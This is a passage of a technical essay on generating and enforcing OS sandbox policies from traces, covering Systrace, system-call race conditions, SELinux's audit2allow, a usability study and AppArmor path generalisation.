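The best evidence that ordinary people could work under Systrace comes from monkey.org. Its administrators confined more than 200 users by replacing their login shell, the program that runs their commands, with one that starts under Systrace. Systrace enforced a common set of policies without asking users questions. It denied anything the policies did not cover and logged the attempt so that an administrator could extend the policy. By the time of Provos's 2003 paper, there were separate policies for about 250 applications. *Systrace Shell Wrapper*, a March 2003 note on Provos's website, describes all user accounts as still running this way about ten months after Song's message, so Systrace probably did not constantly break people's work.

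Provos found that the policies permitted an average of 71 system calls per application, out of several hundred on a typical Unix system. Most policies permitted between 60 and 90. The counts clustered at 64, for simple utilities such as `cat` and `chmod`, and at 87, for the programs of the MH mail system. Of the policy statements, 24% dealt with reading files, 6% with writing files and 5% with starting other programs.

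These counts seem to include calls the applications don't need, although Provos describes them as the calls the applications require. The policy that InformIT learned from `ls` names 18 different calls. One of these, `fsread`, stands for several, but the total is still far below 64, and `cat` does a simpler job than `ls`. Song's practice of including many calls by default probably explains the difference. The MH programs also all had identical policies. Provos attributes their higher count partly to network connections, but a program that only displays stored mail has no evident reason to make them. The average of 71 therefore measures how much the policies permitted, and is only an upper limit on what the programs needed, if the policies broke nothing.

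Song's defaults were reasonable if the extra calls were harmless, as most probably were. But Provos notes that some Unix system calls had recently turned out not to check their arguments properly, which would let an intruder run code inside the kernel. One of the flaws he cites was in OpenBSD's `select`, which programs use to wait for input. An administrator would have had no reason to leave such a call off the default list.

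Over two months, Systrace recorded about 350,000 log entries for 142 users, or roughly 40 per user per day. It logged every denied call, but also every program start and network connection, including those it permitted, so the total is not a count of violations. Provos used the logs to look for unusual users by comparing the number of programs each one ran with the number of calls Systrace denied.

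The "user" with the most violations was the web server, which kept trying to run scripts that customers had written for their own web pages. Provos doesn't say whether monkey.org meant to forbid those scripts, and the log would have looked the same whether the policy was working as intended or was missing a rule that customers needed. He also reports no test of the policies against a list of what the programs needed, and no attack that they stopped. The deployment shows that a small staff could write about 250 policies that users tolerated, but the shares of unneeded and missing permissions remain unknown.

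## Pitfalls of checking accesses at the system call

A file name in a learned Systrace rule is the daemon's translation of what the program asked for. The kernel may have opened a different file, because a system call rarely contains enough information to identify a resource. Relative file names are one example, and MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025), notes for an operating systems course, gives others. File descriptor 5 refers to whichever open file or connection the program last attached to that number, and the meaning of a memory address argument depends on what the memory holds at that moment. The monitor has to work out what these arguments refer to, and some of the information it uses can change before the call runs.

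### Lessons from Janus

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes the mistakes made in building Janus, a sandbox whose design closely resembles Systrace's. People write Janus's policies by hand, but most of the mistakes were in working out which resource a system call accesses, and a tool that learns policies has to do this too.

Some pitfalls came from copying the kernel's bookkeeping. Suppose a policy lets a web server listen on port 80 with TCP, the protocol that web pages normally use, but not with UDP, a simpler protocol that the server may use only for its own queries. Janus recorded each socket's protocol when the program created the socket, and checked that record when the program asked to listen. But Unix lets a program reassign a descriptor number to another socket, and Janus did not update its record when this happened. A program could therefore listen with UDP on a descriptor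 that Janus had recorded as TCP. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code, and several other people read it without noticing the error, which was found only during a rewrite years later. The new version got the protocol from the kernel when deciding whether to allow the request.

Janus also tried to resolve file names itself. On Linux, the directory `/proc/self` describes whichever process accesses it, so a monitor that resolves a path there finds information about itself instead of the program. The program may also have a different root directory from the monitor, so the same path can lead to different files. A trace with such an error would name the wrong file, and the learned rule would permit that file and deny the one the program used. Garfinkel had the kernel resolve each name on the program's behalf, which also removed several hundred lines from the policy engine.

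A program can also reach a resource without making the calls that a monitor watches. When a program crashes, the kernel may write a copy of its memory to a file that the program never opened. One process can also pass an open file to another through a local socket. Garfinkel imagines two confined programs, one allowed to read secrets and the other allowed to use the network, but neither allowed to do both. If the monitor overlooks files passed this way, the two programs can leak the secrets together.

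A more everyday example is nscd, which caches user and host names. A program allowed to use nscd's socket can get data from files its own policy doesn't mention, because nscd reads them on its behalf. The trace shows only that the program contacted the socket. A malicious process allowed to create sockets in the socket's directory can also impersonate nscd and give other programs a false list of users. Provos accepted that Systrace cannot observe what such helpers do, and left policy writers to consider the consequences.

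Refusing a call can also do harm. Many servers start as root and then call `setuid` to give up root's rights. Garfinkel found several common FreeBSD servers that never check whether this call succeeded, so if a sandbox refuses it, they keep running as root. Garfinkel recommends allowing all calls that reduce privileges, or stopping the program altogether. In August 2003 Theo de Raadt, the leader of OpenBSD, warned on the Bugtraq list that someone using a tool like Systrace would one day accidentally create a security hole. Clements (2003), in *Re: Buffer overflow prevention*, replied with an existing case in which a root process without the capability CAP_SETUID fails to give up root's rights and continues to run as root.

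If a server drops its privileges only after some event, such as a login, and that event never happened in training, the learned policy may refuse the call that drops them. The server would then seem to work normally while holding more privileges than its programmers intended. The missing rule could therefore go unnoticed, although missing rules are expected to show up when something breaks.

### Two processes and one file name

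The check-to-use race (TOCTOU, "time of check to time of use") arises because the monitor and the kernel read the same argument at different times. The program passes small arguments, such as numbers, in the processor's registers, and the kernel copies them immediately. A file name is too long for a register, so the program passes the address where the name begins. The monitor reads the name from the program's memory to check it, and after the monitor approves, the kernel reads the name again to open the file.

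Suppose a policy lets a program running as root read only `/tmp/foo`, and two of the program's processes share the memory that holds the file name. The first process asks to open `/tmp/foo`, and the monitor reads the name and approves the request. Before the kernel reads the name itself, the second process changes it to `/etc/shadow`, the file that holds the encrypted passwords. The kernel opens `/etc/shadow`, but the monitor's log shows an approved request for `/tmp/foo`. Pausing the first process during the check does not help, because the second is still running. Threads in the same program always share memory in this way.

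The meaning of a name can also change while its text stays the same. Another process may redirect a symbolic link or move a directory, or another thread may change the current directory that both threads use. Garfinkel tells how hard it was to stop the link trick by forbidding operations:

- Janus could forbid links to files outside the program's permissions, but older links and those made by other processes would remain.
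- It could also forbid creating and renaming links, but a program could rename the directory that contained one.
- It could refuse to open links at all, but the kernel's option for this examined only the last part of a path, and any directory on the way might be a link.

Garfinkel concluded that forbidding operations could not solve the problem in general. The safe alternative was to follow a path one directory at a time and check every step, either by making the program do this or by having a trusted process open files for it. Janus protected against changes in memory by copying the arguments into the kernel before checking them and making the kernel use the copy. This took about a quarter of the kernel module's code, and Janus still did not support multithreaded programs.

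### Systrace's defence, on paper and in the released version

Provos knew about the race before he published his paper. The FreeBSD developer Robert Watson reports in a message, *Which approach should be taken for audit subsystem* (2003), that he had pointed it out to Provos, who considered three remedies. Systrace could write the checked argument to a random place in the program's memory, which would make the race harder, but still possible, to win. It could lock the memory page that held the argument, which might break programs legitimately using the rest of the page. Or it could keep the argument in a buffer inside the kernel, which would require changing the kernel's basic copying functions. According to Watson, Provos chose the buffer.

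In Provos's published design, the kernel keeps the daemon's resolved arguments in a buffer that the program can read but not change, and performs the call with them. A fully resolved name contains no symbolic links, so the kernel refuses to follow any during the call, and the call fails if someone adds a link to the path after the check. Provos therefore wrote that evasion attacks "are no longer possible", assuming that an attacker does not control the file system. He also explained that the sandbox MAPbox was unsafe because it put rewritten arguments on the program's stack, where another thread could change them.

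The versions of Systrace in OpenBSD and NetBSD let a program change its system call arguments after they had been checked, because they put the rewritten arguments in the "stack gap", a reserved area of the program's own memory. Provos (2007), in *Evading System Sandbox Containment*, says that the prototype in the Systrace paper had used a kernel buffer instead, which made it slightly slower, but does not explain why the released code went without it. The paper's argument against the race was therefore sound for the prototype but did not apply to the released code. The "BUGS" section of Systrace's manual, as quoted by a reader of OSNews' *cambridge researcher breaks opennetbsd systrace*, did warn that programs sharing their whole memory might replace arguments after the check and escape the policy.

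### Watson's results in 2007

In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson tested three systems that intercept calls in this way. A wrapper is code that runs before and after the kernel's own handling of a call.

| System | What Watson examined | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| GSWTK, a research toolkit for writing wrappers | 23 wrappers supplied with it | 16 had at least one flaw; attackers could get past access checks or hide from logs and intrusion detectors |
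| Systrace on NetBSD and OpenBSD | The monitor mode of a prerelease version of Sudo, which logs the commands people run with another user's rights | The log could contain commands other than those that ran |
| Systrace on NetBSD and OpenBSD | Sysjail, which confines programs, including root's, to part of a machine | A confined program could use a network address outside its confinement |
| CerbNG, a rule system for FreeBSD | Rules supplied with it | Attackers could get past checks and falsify the log of commands |

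Watson demonstrated the flaws in some of the GSWTK wrappers and found the others by inspecting the code. He succeeded in every case where he attempted an attack. In GSWTK, which runs entirely inside the kernel, the gap between check and use was typically 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about 2 to 5 microseconds on his 3.2 GHz machine. In Sudo's monitor, which had to wait for Systrace's daemon, the gap was more than 430,000 cycles, or over 130 microseconds. The shorter gap gave no useful protection. Single-processor machines were vulnerable too, because the kernel can pause partway through a call and let another process run. On OpenBSD, Watson also found that the stack gap could fail to protect programs without threads.

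The GSWTK wrappers that relied only on a call's number, such as one that counted calls and another that looked for unusual sequences of them, were safe because the number is passed in a register. A learned list of permitted calls is therefore more reliable than a learned list of file names. But according to Tenable's *CVE 2009 0343*, an entry in a catalogue of security flaws, Systrace on 64-bit Linux could mistake a call made in the older 32-bit format, which numbers its calls differently, for another call that the policy permitted.

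Provos replied that the kernel buffer was an obvious solution and that he hoped OpenBSD and NetBSD would soon adopt it. In a comment on *Exploiting races in system call wrappers* (Edge, 2007), one of GSWTK's programmers wrote that they had known about the problem and had never intended the toolkit for production use. He added that moving the arguments elsewhere in the program's memory would only shorten the race. CerbNG's co-author, Dawidek, had said in *systrace for FreeBSD 5.1* (2003) that CerbNG was already free of such races, but Watson found errors in the memory protection it relied on. According to OSNews, Sysjail's developers withdrew their software and advised against using it. Watson says in *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, that all the vendors had at least six months'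 notice.

NetBSD first disabled Systrace by default and then removed it on 31 December 2007. Zoulas (2008), in *Re: CVS commit*, gave the stack gap as the reason and said that a fix would need a completely different way of passing arguments to calls. Metzger had wanted Systrace for confining simple servers. In *Re: compat_hpux, systrace* (2007), he called the implementation broken but the ability to constrain programs "of tremendous value", and wanted someone to rebuild it properly. David Laight answered that it would be extremely difficult for anything like Systrace to succeed against programs trying to break it.

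### A correct rule for the wrong file

During a training run with a well-behaved program these races should be rare, because nothing is trying to swap one name for another. The names in the trace will then usually be the right ones, and the damage comes when the policy goes into force. Suppose Systrace has learned this rule:

`native-fsread: filename eq "/tmp/foo" then permit`

The trace was accurate and the program needs the file, so a reviewer would approve the rule. But if an intruder who controls the program can win the race, the rule permits reading any file that the program's account can read. The excess rate calculated from the policy text is zero, but the actual rate would then be very large. Tightening the rule would not help because it already names a single file.

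Provos proposed logging the accesses that a program needs, to deal with their abuse. Watson's results also weaken this defence, because an intruder who can make the log show a harmless command evades the audit trail as well as the policy. Tools that turn logs into rules add a further risk, because an administrator who extends a policy from a falsified log approves accesses that never took place. If a program is being confined because it may be hostile, and the monitor reads file names from memory the program can still change, the program's trace should not count as reliable evidence.

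### Checks inside the kernel

The solution is to check the name after the kernel has made its own copy. In *Re: The disappearing sys_call_table export*, a message from May 2003, Werner Almesberger quotes another Linux developer, Arjan van de Ven, as saying that the only solution is to check and log inside the system call, after that single copy. Almesberger mentions other solutions, such as locking the memory, but calls them inferior.

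Linux Security Modules, the framework that AppArmor and SELinux use, works roughly this way. The kernel copies the file name, finds the file it refers to, and then calls the security module at a "hook", a fixed point in the kernel code. If the module approves, the kernel proceeds with the file it has already found, so changing the name in the program's memory no longer affects which file is used. Grsecurity places its checks at similar points. The denial record comes from the same check, so it describes the file that the program was about to reach. A trace from these tools is therefore better evidence than one from Systrace, even if the resulting rules look alike.

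The hooks have to be in the right places, and the kernel has to keep the resource from changing during the check. FreeBSD's framework locks the resource while a policy examines it. The kauth framework in NetBSD and Mac OS X can pass the decision to an ordinary process. Watson notes that the kernel cannot hold some of its locks while a hook waits for that process, so part of the old problem can return.

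Logging can introduce separate errors. Woodhouse (2005), in *audit vs. ptrace races*, noticed that Linux's audit system recorded a call's arguments before the kernel gave a debugger the chance to change them, so the log could describe a different call from the one the kernel performed. Woodhouse wanted to reverse the order and to log the copy of the arguments that the kernel takes when it performs the call.

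Path-based tools still have some of the problems Garfinkel described. AppArmor gets the file itself from the hook, so it checks the right file, but it then works out the file's path and compares that with the profile. If a process outside the profile puts a different file at a path named in a rule, the rule covers the new file. Unix also lets one file have several names, called hard links, and a profile may permit one name and not mention another. SELinux avoids both problems by attaching its labels to the files.

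None of the frameworks solves the problem of helpers such as nscd. Apache's AppArmor profile contains a line for nscd's directory, but that line doesn't show what nscd will read for Apache. An AppArmor or SELinux policy can also cause the problem Clements described, by withholding CAP_SETUID from a server that never checks whether it has given up root's rights.

### Monitors that miss calls

Programmers still build monitors around system calls because this requires no change to the kernel. Linux offers several interfaces for this, each with drawbacks. Seccomp, the mechanism behind most container filters, can decide quickly inside the kernel, but when used this way it cannot read arguments stored in the program's memory. This protects it from the race, but it also means that its rules cannot name a file. Ptrace, the debugging interface, lets a monitor read everything but is slow. Provos warned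 in *Systrace 1.6e* that ptrace was not designed for security, and that the version of Systrace built on it could restrict programs only when nobody was trying to get around it.

*Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) examines two recent tools, zpoline and lazypoline, that avoid the overhead of these interfaces by rewriting a program's machine code so that its calls go first to a monitor in the program's own memory. Both tools miss every call made before the monitor has loaded. They also load the monitor through an environment variable, a setting that a program passes to the programs it starts, so if a program starts another with an empty set of variables, the new program runs without the monitor. Gómez Moreno and colleagues discovered this when one of their test programs did it by accident. A trace made with either tool would have gaps that its log does not show.

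The two tools can also mistake other bytes for a system-call instruction and overwrite them, which corrupts the program. To prevent this, Gómez Moreno and colleagues built K23. In a training run on harmless inputs, K23 records which of the program's instructions make system calls. It found 7 for `pwd`, which prints the name of the current directory, and 92 for Redis. K23 later rewrites only these instructions and catches calls from all others through a slower kernel mechanism. At startup it uses ptrace, which catches calls from the first instruction onward. If the training run misses an instruction, the program only runs slightly slower, whereas a learned access policy with the same gap would block the program.

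K23 addresses the missed calls, but it does not ensure that a call's arguments stay the same until the kernel reads them. Its fast monitor shares the program's memory, so a separate mechanism has to stop an intruder from tampering with the monitor. When the monitor passes on a call that refers to a file name, the kernel still has to read that name from memory, and another thread may be able to change it first. This hardly matters for a tool that only observes or debugs cooperative programs, but a tool that enforces file rules on a hostile program still needs a check inside the kernel or a copy of the arguments that the program cannot alter.

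### Systrace's removal from OpenBSD

OpenBSD kept Systrace for more than eight years after Watson's paper. Its developers had come to doubt the approach by 2015, when OpenBSD slides described Systrace as "Designed for fine-grained control, but fails". According to the slides, some of the races came from the way BSD system calls receive their arguments. The problem calls named in later slides were those whose arguments point to further pointers. For these calls, a monitor has to follow a chain of addresses through memory that the program can change.

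On 25 April 2016, the developer Ted Unangst removed Systrace from the OpenBSD build, and in the commit message he called pledge the future. With pledge, a program itself declares the kinds of system calls it will need. Unangst deleted Systrace's kernel code the same day. OpenBSD 6.0 came out at the start of September, and a reader of LWN's *OpenBSD 6.0* (2016) commented that Systrace was missing from it.

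## Turning SELinux denials into allow rules with audit2allow

SELinux gives every process and file a label, and its allow rules specify what processes with one label may do to files with another. This method is called type enforcement. Because the rules contain no file names, a rule learned from a single access also covers every other file with the same label, and the administrator who loads the rule may not know which files those are.

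### Labels and types

A label consists of a user, a role, a type and, optionally, a security level. On Fedora, the Apache web server runs with the label `system_u:system_r:httpd_t:s0`. Allow rules use only the type, here `httpd_t`. A process's type is also called its domain. Žárský (2018), in *Extending audit2allow to Provide More Restrictive Solutions*, a bachelor's thesis from Brno University of Technology, counts 4,845 types on Fedora 27.

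The policy determines the label of each new process and file. When systemd, whose domain is `init_t`, starts a program file of type `httpd_exec_t`, a rule moves the new process into `httpd_t`. A new file normally takes the type of its directory. SELinux stores the label with the file, so moving or renaming the file doesn't change its label. Copying creates a new file, which gets a new label.

An allow rule has four elements, as in this example:

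`allow httpd_t samba_share_t:file { getattr open read };`

The rule lets processes in `httpd_t` open and read files of type `samba_share_t` and check their status. This type is meant for files that the Samba server shares over a network. The word `file` is the object class. Directories, network sockets and other kinds of resource have their own classes and permissions.

### A denial record, field by field

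Suppose an administrator writes a web page in `/root`, the home directory of the root account, and then moves it to `/var/www/html`, where Apache looks for pages. When a visitor requests the page, Apache can't read it, and SELinux logs a denial. SELinux calls such a record an AVC message, after the access vector cache, in which the kernel stores recent decisions. Žárský gives a record for this case, with these fields:

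| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `msg=audit(1226270358.848:238)` | The time, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 9 November 2008), and the event's serial number |
| `denied { read }` | The permission that the process lacked |
| `pid=13349` | The process number |
| `comm="httpd"` | The name of the program |
| `name="my_file.html"` | The file's name, without its directory |
| `dev=dm-0` and `ino=218171` | The storage device and the file's number on it |
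| `scontext=system_u:system_r:httpd_t:s0` | The label of the process |
| `tcontext=system_u:object_r:admin_home_t:s0` | The label of the file |
| `tclass=file` | The object class |

The file has the type `admin_home_t`, which it got in `/root` and kept after the move. The log usually contains a second record with the same serial number, which describes the system call and gives the program's full path. Newer systems also add a field to the AVC message that shows whether the process was in permissive mode. A record of a refused status check (`getattr`) gives the file's full path, but many other records give only its name.

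### From records to rules

The source code that MacMillan and Walsh (2006) published as *audit2allow* shows how the tool gets from the log to the rules:

1. It reads denial records from the audit log, a file or another program's output. Options limit it to records since the last boot or the last policy load, or to types that match a pattern.
2. It checks each record against a policy, normally the one in force, to find out why SELinux refused the access.
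3. It reduces each record to a source type, a target type, an object class and a permission. The Android Open Source Project's *Code Overview* calls this combination an access vector.
4. It merges access vectors that have the same source type, target type and object class, and combines their permissions.
5. It prints the rules. In the code for this step, MacMillan (2006) creates one allow rule for each access vector.

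For example, if SELinux blocks Apache from checking the status of one `samba_share_t` file and then from opening and reading another, the tool prints the single rule shown earlier, which grants all three permissions.

The tool ignores most of each record when it writes a rule, including when, how often and why the denial happened. A single denial therefore produces the same rule as a thousand repeats, and a denial provoked by an attack also becomes a rule.

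The rule also omits the program's name, which matters when several programs run in one domain. CentOS's *Minor Customizations of the Existing Policy*, an older guide for administrators, gives the example of the logging server syslog-ng. Some of the denial records come from the server itself and others from `/bin/bash`, a command shell running in the same domain, `syslogd_t`. The shell tried to read a file listing the mounted file systems. Audit2allow turned that denial into a rule for `syslogd_t`, so the logging server can now read that file too, along with every other file of the same type.

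Audit2allow also writes rules for every program with a denial in the log unless someone filters the records first. Red Hat shows how to filter them by searching the log for one program's name and passing only the matching lines to the tool.

### The moved web page

From the record for the moved web page, the procedure gives this rule:

`allow httpd_t admin_home_t:file read;`

The rule names one domain, one type and one permission, but SELinux by default gives the type `admin_home_t` to nearly everything in `/root`. The rule therefore lets Apache read the notes, scripts and backups that the administrator keeps there, and any added later. Systrace's automatic mode would have written a rule for the single file. AppArmor's tool would have proposed a directory pattern and asked the administrator to accept it. With audit2allow, how far the rule generalises depends on a labelling scheme that somebody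 else designed for other purposes, and the rule doesn't show how many files it covers.

Žárský slightly overstates the damage in saying the web server would gain access to all of root's files. Apache would also need SELinux's permission to search root's directories and would still have to pass the ordinary Unix checks. But the rule removes part of the protection SELinux adds to those checks.

The correct fix is to run `restorecon` on the file. This applies `httpd_sys_content_t`, the default label for the file's current location. The policy already allows Apache to read files of that type, so no new rule is needed. The administrator could have avoided the problem by copying the page instead of moving it.

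Network ports cause the same problem, since they also have types. In another of Žárský's examples, a program in the domain `my_app_t` tries to listen on port 43. Fedora gives the type `reserved_port_t` to every port from 1 to 511 that has no more specific type. The rule audit2allow proposes would let the program listen on every port of that type. An administrator could instead give port 43 its own type and permit only that, but would have to invent the new type, since the denial record doesn't contain it.

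Developers have tried to make audit2allow recognise wrong labels. A Fedora patch added a comment to the output when a file was mislabelled, giving the `restorecon` command to fix it. Žárský added a similar warning, which appears when the label in the record differs from the default for the file's path. This check works only if the record contains the path, so it would miss the moved web page in the record above. Searching the disk for a file with a matching name and inode number can recover some paths, but the search depends on an index that may not include the file.

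### What to try before adding a rule

Red Hat advises administrators to check for other fixes before using audit2allow. They should first look for a wrong label, which is a common cause of denials, and then for a change in a program's configuration that the SELinux policy doesn't account for. The second problem can often be solved with a Boolean, which turns a prepared group of rules on or off. For example, `samba_enable_home_dirs` lets Samba share users' home directories. If neither a new label nor a Boolean solves the problem, administrators can use audit2allow to create a local module, which is a small addition to the policy. Red Hat also asks them to report missing rules as bugs, since these usually come from mistakes in the policy it supplies.

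Red Hat's troubleshooting program, sealert, presents the options in roughly this order and attaches a confidence score to each. In one example, Apache fails to check the status of a page that has the type `samba_share_t`. Sealert gives a score of 92.2 to restoring the default label, 7.83 to applying a label for public files that several servers may read, and 1.41 to creating a new module with audit2allow.

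In the syslog-ng example from CentOS, the server kept its logs in a directory under `/usr`, so audit2allow proposed rules that would let it create, change and delete files of type `usr_t`, a general type for files in `/usr`. Changing the directory's type to `var_log_t`, the type for logs, made those rules unnecessary. But the guide changes the label on `/usr/local/logs/` and then makes the setting permanent for a different directory, `/usr/syslog`. The next time someone restored the default labels, the logs would lose their new type and the denials would return.

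Sometimes the best response to a denial is to keep refusing the access. With the option `-D`, audit2allow writes dontaudit rules instead of allow rules, so SELinux still blocks the access but stops logging it. In an example from Red Hat's *Analyzing SELinux denial messages*, `passwd`, the program that changes passwords, tries to write to `/root/test`, a file it doesn't need. Sealert's first suggestion, with a score of 86.2, is to report a bug and silence the record. To see the silenced denial later, an administrator has to switch off every dontaudit rule with `semodule -DB`, which also brings back the records of harmless probing.

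### Interfaces

With the `-R` option, audit2allow looks for an interface, a named group of rules that the policy's developers have prepared for a common task. For the refused status check on a file of type `samba_share_t`, Žárský shows the tool proposing `samba_read_share_files(httpd_t)`, which also lets Apache read such files. This is a reasonable guess, because a web server that checks a page's status will usually read it next. Without `-R`, audit2allow would have needed further denials before proposing read access.

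The matching code in a copy of the library published by Google Nest gives each interface a score that rises with the access it grants beyond the request, and audit2allow picks the best match. That match can still grant far more than the program needs, since the tool can choose only from existing interfaces. Srivastava and Walsh (2010) warn in the manual page *audit2allow* that the matching may be inaccurate. CentOS nevertheless recommends replacing learned rules with ready-made groups where possible, so that local rules also benefit from later corrections to the main policy.

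### Why denials appear one at a time

To send a page, Apache needs separate permissions to check the file's status, open it and read it. Since the first refusal in enforcing mode ends the attempt, the administrator has to write a rule, load the new policy and try again for each permission. CentOS describes this loop and suggests a final run of audit2allow over the whole log to merge the rules from the different rounds. For example, if one round produced a rule for checking a directory's status and another a rule for searching it, the final run puts both permissions into one rule.

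Permissive mode avoids the repetition. The command `semanage permissive -a httpd_t` turns it on for every process in a single domain, and it stays on until someone runs the command with `-d` instead of `-a`. An administrator who forgets this step leaves Apache without SELinux's protection, even though the policy is still in place. Developers use the same method for new programs. According to Žárský, they can run a program's test suite in permissive mode, generate a module from the denials and then edit the module by hand.

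### Warnings from the tool and its critics

The manual page advises care with the tool's output and says that defining new domains or types is often better than "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes recommended by this utility". An administrator could follow this advice by giving the moved page a suitable type instead of letting Apache access `admin_home_t` files. The manual page adds that a program may work perfectly well without the access it was refused.

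Audit2allow also prints warnings as comments next to the rules. One comment lists a Boolean that would permit the access. Another marks a denial caused by a constraint, a separate restriction on labels that the printed allow rule would not lift. If a program was denied write access, the tool may list the types the program can already write to, which can help the administrator find a better label.

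With the option `-M`, which builds a module ready for loading, the tool writes the rules and comments to a file. On the screen it prints the word "IMPORTANT" in a row of asterisks, followed by the command that loads the module, so an administrator who just follows the on-screen instructions never sees the comments. CentOS warns much more bluntly that a generated rule is not necessarily good or secure. In its example, a program asks to read and write `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts, and audit2allow would still write the rule. Policy developers can exclude some dangerous permissions in advance with neverallow statements, but the administrator has to judge the rest.

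A technical reviewer of O'Reilly's book on SELinux called audit2allow "evil". O'Reilly's *Using Audit2allow* replies that the tool is less to blame than the way people misuse it, especially new administrators who accept every rule. This is only partly convincing. *Using Audit2allow* also points out that the tool takes the existing types and labels as given and doesn't help create a new domain. Even a careful administrator will find nothing obviously wrong with the rule for the moved web page without knowing which files have the type `admin_home_t`, and audit2allow does not list them.

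### A test with 39 users

In *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) tested how well people could use SELinux, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM, a system that Schreuders and Payne had designed. In FBAC-LSM, users choose descriptions such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and the system assembles the permissions without running the program. The 39 participants, mainly information technology students and members of a Linux user group and a security association, each used all three systems in random order after watching instruction videos.

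The participants had to confine two programs: the web browser Opera and KSirtet, a game similar to Tetris that the researchers had modified to behave like a Trojan horse. The researchers had also loosened the Unix permissions on the test machines so that the game could reach normally protected files. Afterwards they tested 52 sensitive accesses on each participant's machines, 23 for Opera and 29 for the game, and counted those that the programs could still make.

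| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average usability rating (0 to 100) | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Participants with an enforced policy for Opera | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Participants with an enforced policy under which Opera ran | 3 of 31 | 14 of 38 | 34 of 39 |
| Participants with an enforced policy for the game | 2 of 9 | 27 of 38 | 32 of 39 |
| Average number of sensitive accesses still possible, out of 52 | 43.0 | 30.3 | 14.3 |
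| Average time taken (minutes) | 45 | 29 | 40 |

The totals differ because the researchers had to leave out some results. Seven of the SELinux machines no longer started, apparently because of rules participants had added, and two machines crashed for other reasons. For the game, an existing SELinux policy prevented 22 participants from creating a new one, and the researchers did not notice this until late in the study.

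With SELinux, participants had to create a basic policy in a graphical program, complete it with audit2allow and other command-line tools, and edit a file to turn on enforcement. Several stopped when they reached the command line, and some never turned on enforcement. Opera often failed to start because dontaudit rules had kept some of the accesses it needed out of the log. Participants could switch on full logging, but this produced many unrelated records. Schreuders and colleagues believe that most participants did not change any of the rules that audit2allow generated, but did not measure this.

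The study is good evidence that beginners struggled to complete Fedora 11's SELinux procedure, which dates from 2009. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of audit2allow's rules, because so few participants got far enough to enforce any. The SELinux machines left so many sensitive accesses open mainly because most of their programs were not confined at all. The researchers also chose the tasks for comparing their own system with the others, although they did not tell participants that they had made it.

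The study's results on AppArmor matter for SELinux too, because both tools rely on a person to reject bad rules. Schreuders and colleagues report that 74% of participants with an enforced AppArmor policy let the game read the file of encrypted passwords, against 6% with FBAC-LSM. But their detailed results show that the 74% is a share of all 38 AppArmor machines, including 11 with no policy in force. Without those 11, the figure is about 17 of 27, or 63%, which is still far above the 6% for FBAC-LSM, a figure that already excludes such machines. The participants who noticed nothing suspicious included security professionals and Linux administrators. Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, which probably explains why AppArmor took the least time.

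For Opera, which behaved normally during training, the enforced AppArmor policies were slightly stricter than the FBAC-LSM ones, but nearly half of the AppArmor policies kept Opera from working. Schreuders and colleagues conclude that learning modes are not a viable way for ordinary users to confine their programs. The evidence supports this well for programs that may be malicious, but they think accepting all the suggested rules gives adequate protection for trustworthy programs.

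### Learning from Android devices

Since version 5.0, Android has required every process to run in a confined SELinux domain, so phone makers have to write rules for the components they add. *EASEAndroid* (Wang, Enck and colleagues, 2015) describes this work as error-prone and dependent on long refinement with logs from devices in use. Its system automates the refinement with semi-supervised learning, in which a program uses a set of examples classified by people to classify many others.

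EASEAndroid keeps learning new access patterns from the denial records of Android devices and proposes changes to the policy. Audit2allow treats every denial as a missing permission, whereas a system that classifies denials can also identify accesses that SELinux was right to deny. Records from many devices should also cover more of a program's behaviour than one administrator's tests. However, the system may repeat any mistake in its initial examples across many similar records.

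*SEPAL* (2021) starts from finished rules. It trains a model on the rules in Google's Android Open Source Project, the base from which phone makers build their own versions, and flags makers' rules that look unusual by comparison. *SEPAL* reports that the typical patterns of badly written rules described in studies from 2015 and 2017 hardly appear in the latest Android versions. Makers may well have stopped making those mistakes, but the decline is little evidence about other kinds of mistake, because a search for known patterns can't find new ones. *SEPAL*'s developers built it to address that limitation.

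## Generalising file paths in AppArmor and grsecurity

Suppose a program keeps its data in `/var/lib/app`. During the training run it opens three files there for reading and writing: `sessions/a1f3.tmp`, `sessions/b27c.tmp` and `cache/index.db`. The directory also holds a secret key, `keys/host.key`, which the program doesn't touch during training. In SELinux, labels determine which files a rule covers, but AppArmor and grsecurity rules name paths, so a person or an algorithm has to decide which other paths, if any, the rules should cover.

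| Rules | The next run creates `sessions/c904.tmp` | An intruder in the program opens `keys/host.key` |
|---|---|---|
| The three exact paths | Blocked | Blocked |
| `sessions/*.tmp` and `cache/index.db` | Permitted | Blocked |
| `/var/lib/app/**` | Permitted | Permitted |

If session names are four random hexadecimal digits, 65,536 names are possible, and the next session will almost certainly get one that isn't in the trace. The exact rules then break the program. The broad pattern keeps it working, but lets an intruder copy or replace the host key. The rules in the middle row avoid both problems, but they could still break the program. If it rebuilds its cache once a month in a file named `cache/index.new`, only the broad pattern permits that file.

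### AppArmor's prompts

aa-genprof and aa-logprof base their questions on the system log. In complain mode, the kernel logs each access outside the profile as `ALLOWED`, along with the profile's name, the operation, the full path and the kind of access.

According to the manual page for AppArmor's *aa-logprof*, each prompt shows the path, the access requested and a numbered list of possible rules. Shared bundles of permissions come first, then the literal path, then any patterns. The tool preselects the shortest pattern, or the literal path if there are no patterns. Short patterns are usually broad, so an administrator who accepts a preselected pattern will tend to permit more than the trace contains.

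The administrator can also widen the selected path by pressing G, for "glob last piece" (a glob is a file pattern with wildcards). The first press replaces the last part of the path with `*`, which matches any name in that directory. The next press moves up one directory and uses `**`, which also matches everything in the subdirectories. SUSE's guide to the command-line tools describes another choice, "glob with extension", which keeps the ending of the file name. For the first session file, the choices lead to these rules:

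| Administrator's choice | Path in the rule |
|---|---|
| Allow the literal path | `/var/lib/app/sessions/a1f3.tmp` |
| Glob with extension | `/var/lib/app/sessions/*.tmp` |
| Glob last piece, pressed once | `/var/lib/app/sessions/*` |
| Glob last piece, pressed twice | `/var/lib/app/**` |
| Glob last piece, pressed three times | `/var/lib/**` |

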